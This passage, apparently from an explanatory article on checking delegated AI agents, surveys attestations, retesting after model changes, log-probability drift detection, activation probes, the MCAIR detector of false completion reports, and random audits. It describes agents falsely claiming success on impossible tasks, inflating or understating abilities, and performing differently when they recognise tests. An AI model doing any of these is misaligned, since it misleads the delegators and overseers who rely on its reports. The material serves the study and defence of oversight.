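Mittal considers the evidence the most important part, because an incapable agent can publish a high number but can't easily reproduce a good test result. The size of the test matters too. A rate of 91% on 200 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 94%, while 18 successes in 20 are compatible with anything from 70% to 97%. The orchestrator can also see from the test's description that this 91% is little evidence of how well the agent handles foreign addresses.

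The new fields would be optional, so an agent without them could still get work, but delegators would treat it more cautiously. Mittal rejected a more elaborate format because developers never widely adopted the detailed service descriptions of the 2000s. The paper leaves the exact format to future work.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature cannot replace this evidence, because it proves who issued a card but not that the card's claims are true.

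### What if the tester is corrupt?

An independent organisation can test an agent and sign a statement of the result, called an attestation. The main advantage is that delegators can share the results of one larger test. If ten delegators each run 20 test tasks, each gets a rough estimate, but one attester can run the same total of 200 tasks and give them all a much better estimate.

*AgentDID* (2026) includes an example of such a statement. The example gives an agent's overall score on a named version of a benchmark, its scores in four areas, a link to the full report, and a digital fingerprint of the test data, which lets others check that they have the same data. It doesn't include the model version, so a delegator couldn't tell from the statement alone whether the result still applied.

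A developer could also bribe the attester. Mittal's main safeguard is to have attesters publish enough detail for others to rerun the test, including the random seed and a signed transcript. A public log would preserve every attestation, so an attester couldn't quietly withdraw a false one. Attesters could also put up a deposit that a harmed delegator could claim, and delegators could compare each attester's predictions with the results they get.

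Mittal argues that a corrupt attester removes a saving but doesn't break the system, because a delegator that stops trusting the attester can go back to running its own tests. But the delegator has to notice the problem first. If an attester certifies a 70% migration agent as a 90% one, each job costs 35 on average instead of the promised 15, and the orchestrator may need dozens of checked results to be sure that something is wrong.

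Repeating the test exposes invented results, but it doesn't expose a biased choice of tasks. An attester could honestly report a 95% success rate on a test that avoids everything the agent is bad at. Publishing the tasks lets developers train their agents on them, while keeping them secret requires delegators to trust the attester. One compromise would be to publish each set of tasks after using it and write new ones for the next test.

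### When the model changes

A test result applies to the model that was tested. If the developer replaces that model, the agent's name and card can stay the same while its success rate changes, and even a newer model can lower that rate. *AgentSPEX* (2026) compared two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified before and after an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Live-SWE-agent's score fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, and mini-SWE-agent's fell from 76.8% to 75.6%. With about 500 tasks, the smaller drop could easily be chance, but the larger one probably isn't. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where a stronger model slightly improved a general agent but made several specialised ones worse. A likely reason is that developers had tuned the specialised agents' prompts and tools to the old model.

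An agent's old success rate should therefore no longer count once its model changes, and the agent should be tested again. Otherwise a developer could earn a good result with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures often remain usable after a material change, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence. *MuninAI* comes with a fixed set of test questions for such retesting, and running them on a new model takes one night.

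A certificate can enforce this rule automatically. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent's certificate lists the provider, model and version, and includes a fingerprint of each tool. If the tools no longer match their fingerprints, the agent loses access. For closed-source tools, though, the fingerprint covers only the public description, so the developer can change the tool's code without invalidating the certificate.

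Agents sometimes change without any announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that companies update hosted models without changing the version name or the address customers use. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance also changed at times when its developers had recorded no release. An expiry date on a claim limits the damage from such changes, because the claim lapses even if nobody reports the change.

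*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. It involves repeatedly sending the model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so a statistical test compares their averages from two periods. The method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested.

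Chauvin and colleagues monitored token probabilities from 189 model endpoints for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. A change in these probabilities doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at migrations, and different hardware can also cause one, so a change is best treated as a signal to repeat the test tasks. The method also needs direct access to the model and its token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace provided. An orchestrator that only exchanges messages with another company's agent can't use it.

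### Predicting success from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of competence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They run the model on many tasks, record its activations and the outcomes, and train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict success from the activations.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did this with activations from after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. As baselines, they trained simple predictors on the question's length and on its word frequencies. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

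| Model and task | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes did clearly better than the baselines in mathematics, but in programming much of the signal was already in the words of the question. The probes became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, even though it solved more problems. A small neural network recovered much of that loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning. Because the baselines did not include the model's own stated forecast, it is unclear how much a probe would add to asking the model for one.

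The probes were still useful for choosing between models. On one set of mathematics problems, a system that used them to pick a model for each question matched the strongest model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. The system needed a separate probe for every model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found a similar signal in Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, or 0.84 after removing the effect of prompt length, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. But the problems ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may mostly have detected their difficulty.

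*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many probes used to predict an agent's failure detect how hard the task is rather than whether a particular attempt will succeed. The study used recordings of two open models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. When its probes were used to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, their average AUROC was only 0.51 after up to ten turns of work, where 0.5 is chance. In another collection of coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 across all tasks, although it could not distinguish two attempts at the same one. More than 99.9% of the pairs of attempts compared in such a score differ in task or model.

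A probe that recognises hard tasks can still help an orchestrator decide where to send a job. In one replay of recorded runs with a fixed budget, a policy that used another model's results to estimate difficulty solved 162 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. But the orchestrator shouldn't use such a probe to stop work in progress. In simulations, stopping early began to help only when a monitor could separate attempts at the same task with an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

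### Detecting a false completion report

Probing may be easier after the work, when the agent's record already contains the evidence of failure. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect reports that falsely claim success. Each probe used the agent's activations from the first step, the last few steps before the report and the report itself. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. In some tasks a tool was broken or the required file didn't exist, so the only honest report was that the agent couldn't do the task as requested. Possible tasks served as a comparison.

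| Agent's model | Probe's AUROC | Best judge's AUROC | False reports caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 88% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 83% | 78% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 84% | 75% |

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, both weak by current standards. They read the final report and up to the whole record of the work. Yang, He and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the records. It did about as well as these probes, or better, though on different reports, and it needed no access to the agent's activations.

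The probes' scores are inflated because agents could make false reports only on impossible tasks. About 63% of the honest reports came from possible tasks, so a detector that recognised only whether a task was possible would have an AUROC of about 0.82. The probes scored higher, so they must also have distinguished honest from false reports on the impossible tasks. If the test sets had the same mix as the full data, their AUROC on those tasks alone was at least 0.75 to 0.83.

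The probes transferred well to new instructions, with AUROCs of about 0.90 or higher when the researchers changed how strongly the prompt pushed the agent to finish or to be honest. They transferred less consistently to new kinds of task. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without PDF-reading tasks scored 0.90 on them, but one trained without web research tasks scored 0.50 on those, no better than chance. With up to 36 labelled examples of web research, that score rose to 0.84.

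Xu and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the agent and tell it to check its evidence and correct its report whenever the estimated risk was above 50%. On impossible tasks, this reduced the share of false reports from 81% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 18% for Gemma. Instructing the agent to be honest, without the probe, reduced the shares to 33% and 38%, and using both reduced them to 10% and 14%. The experiment did not include a version that asked for the same check regardless of the estimated risk, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from the extra request.

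A probe can score a step in less than a fifth of a millisecond once the activations are available, while a judge takes one to three seconds. Getting the activations is the difficult part. An agent's developer can get them from an open model that it runs itself, but only the hosting company can get them from a closed model. A delegator would usually have to trust the developer's or host's report of the result, which is another claim to check. Each new model also needs a new probe.

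### Tests and real work

An agent may perform differently when it recognises a test. It might work more carefully, or its developer might have it use a stronger model for jobs that look like tests. An orchestrator can make its tests harder to recognise by drawing them from old jobs, sending them at irregular times and mixing them with new work. Even then, the tests show only how the agent handles the kinds of job they include.

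Random audits of real work avoid both problems. Since the orchestrator chooses which jobs to check after the agent has returned them, the agent can't know which ones to treat with special care. The sample also includes whatever the shop's customers really send, such as an address format that nobody had considered. (Audits can also discourage exaggeration, as the payment rules for competing agents showed.)

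However, audits are slow to detect a change. If the orchestrator audits one job in ten and the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, it will take about 25 jobs on average to catch a failure, and by then about ten jobs will have failed. An audit also takes more work than a test task, because nobody has the right answer in advance. Audits can't reveal understatement either, so the orchestrator should include in its tests some tasks that the agent says it can't do.

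The table compares the methods. "Inflation" means a claim that the agent or its developer knows is too high.

| Method | Honest error | Inflation | Understatement | Drift | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Yes, for the kinds of task tested | Yes, unless the agent treats tests differently | Yes, if it must attempt tasks it would decline | Only if repeated | 20 to over 100 attempts per kind of task, plus preparation | Any delegator |
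| Published claim with evidence | If the test resembles the job | If someone repeats the test | If the measured rate is higher than the agent's forecasts | Declared changes, or after expiry | Low for the delegator | The developer, with others repeating the test |
| Attestation | If the test resembles the job | Yes, if the attester is honest | If the measured rate is higher than the agent's forecasts | Only if renewed | One large test, shared by many delegators | An independent tester |
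| Tracking token probabilities | No | No | No | Yes, but not whether performance changed | Cents per year | Anyone who can get the model's token probabilities |
| Probe before the work | Partly, mostly by recognising hard tasks | Partly | Partly | No, it needs retraining | Many labelled attempts per model, then very little | Whoever runs the model |
| MCAIR | False completion reports only | False completion reports only | No | No, it needs retraining | About a thousand labelled runs per model, then very little | Whoever runs the model |
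| Random audits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but slowly | A full check of each sampled job | Any delegator that can judge the work |

Most delegators can sensibly combine a short test before the first job with random audits afterwards and a new test whenever the model changes or the audits start to show more failures. If an agent does much better on tests than in the audits, it may be recognising the tests, or the real jobs may be harder. The delegator can find out which by giving the agent some of the audited jobs again as tests.
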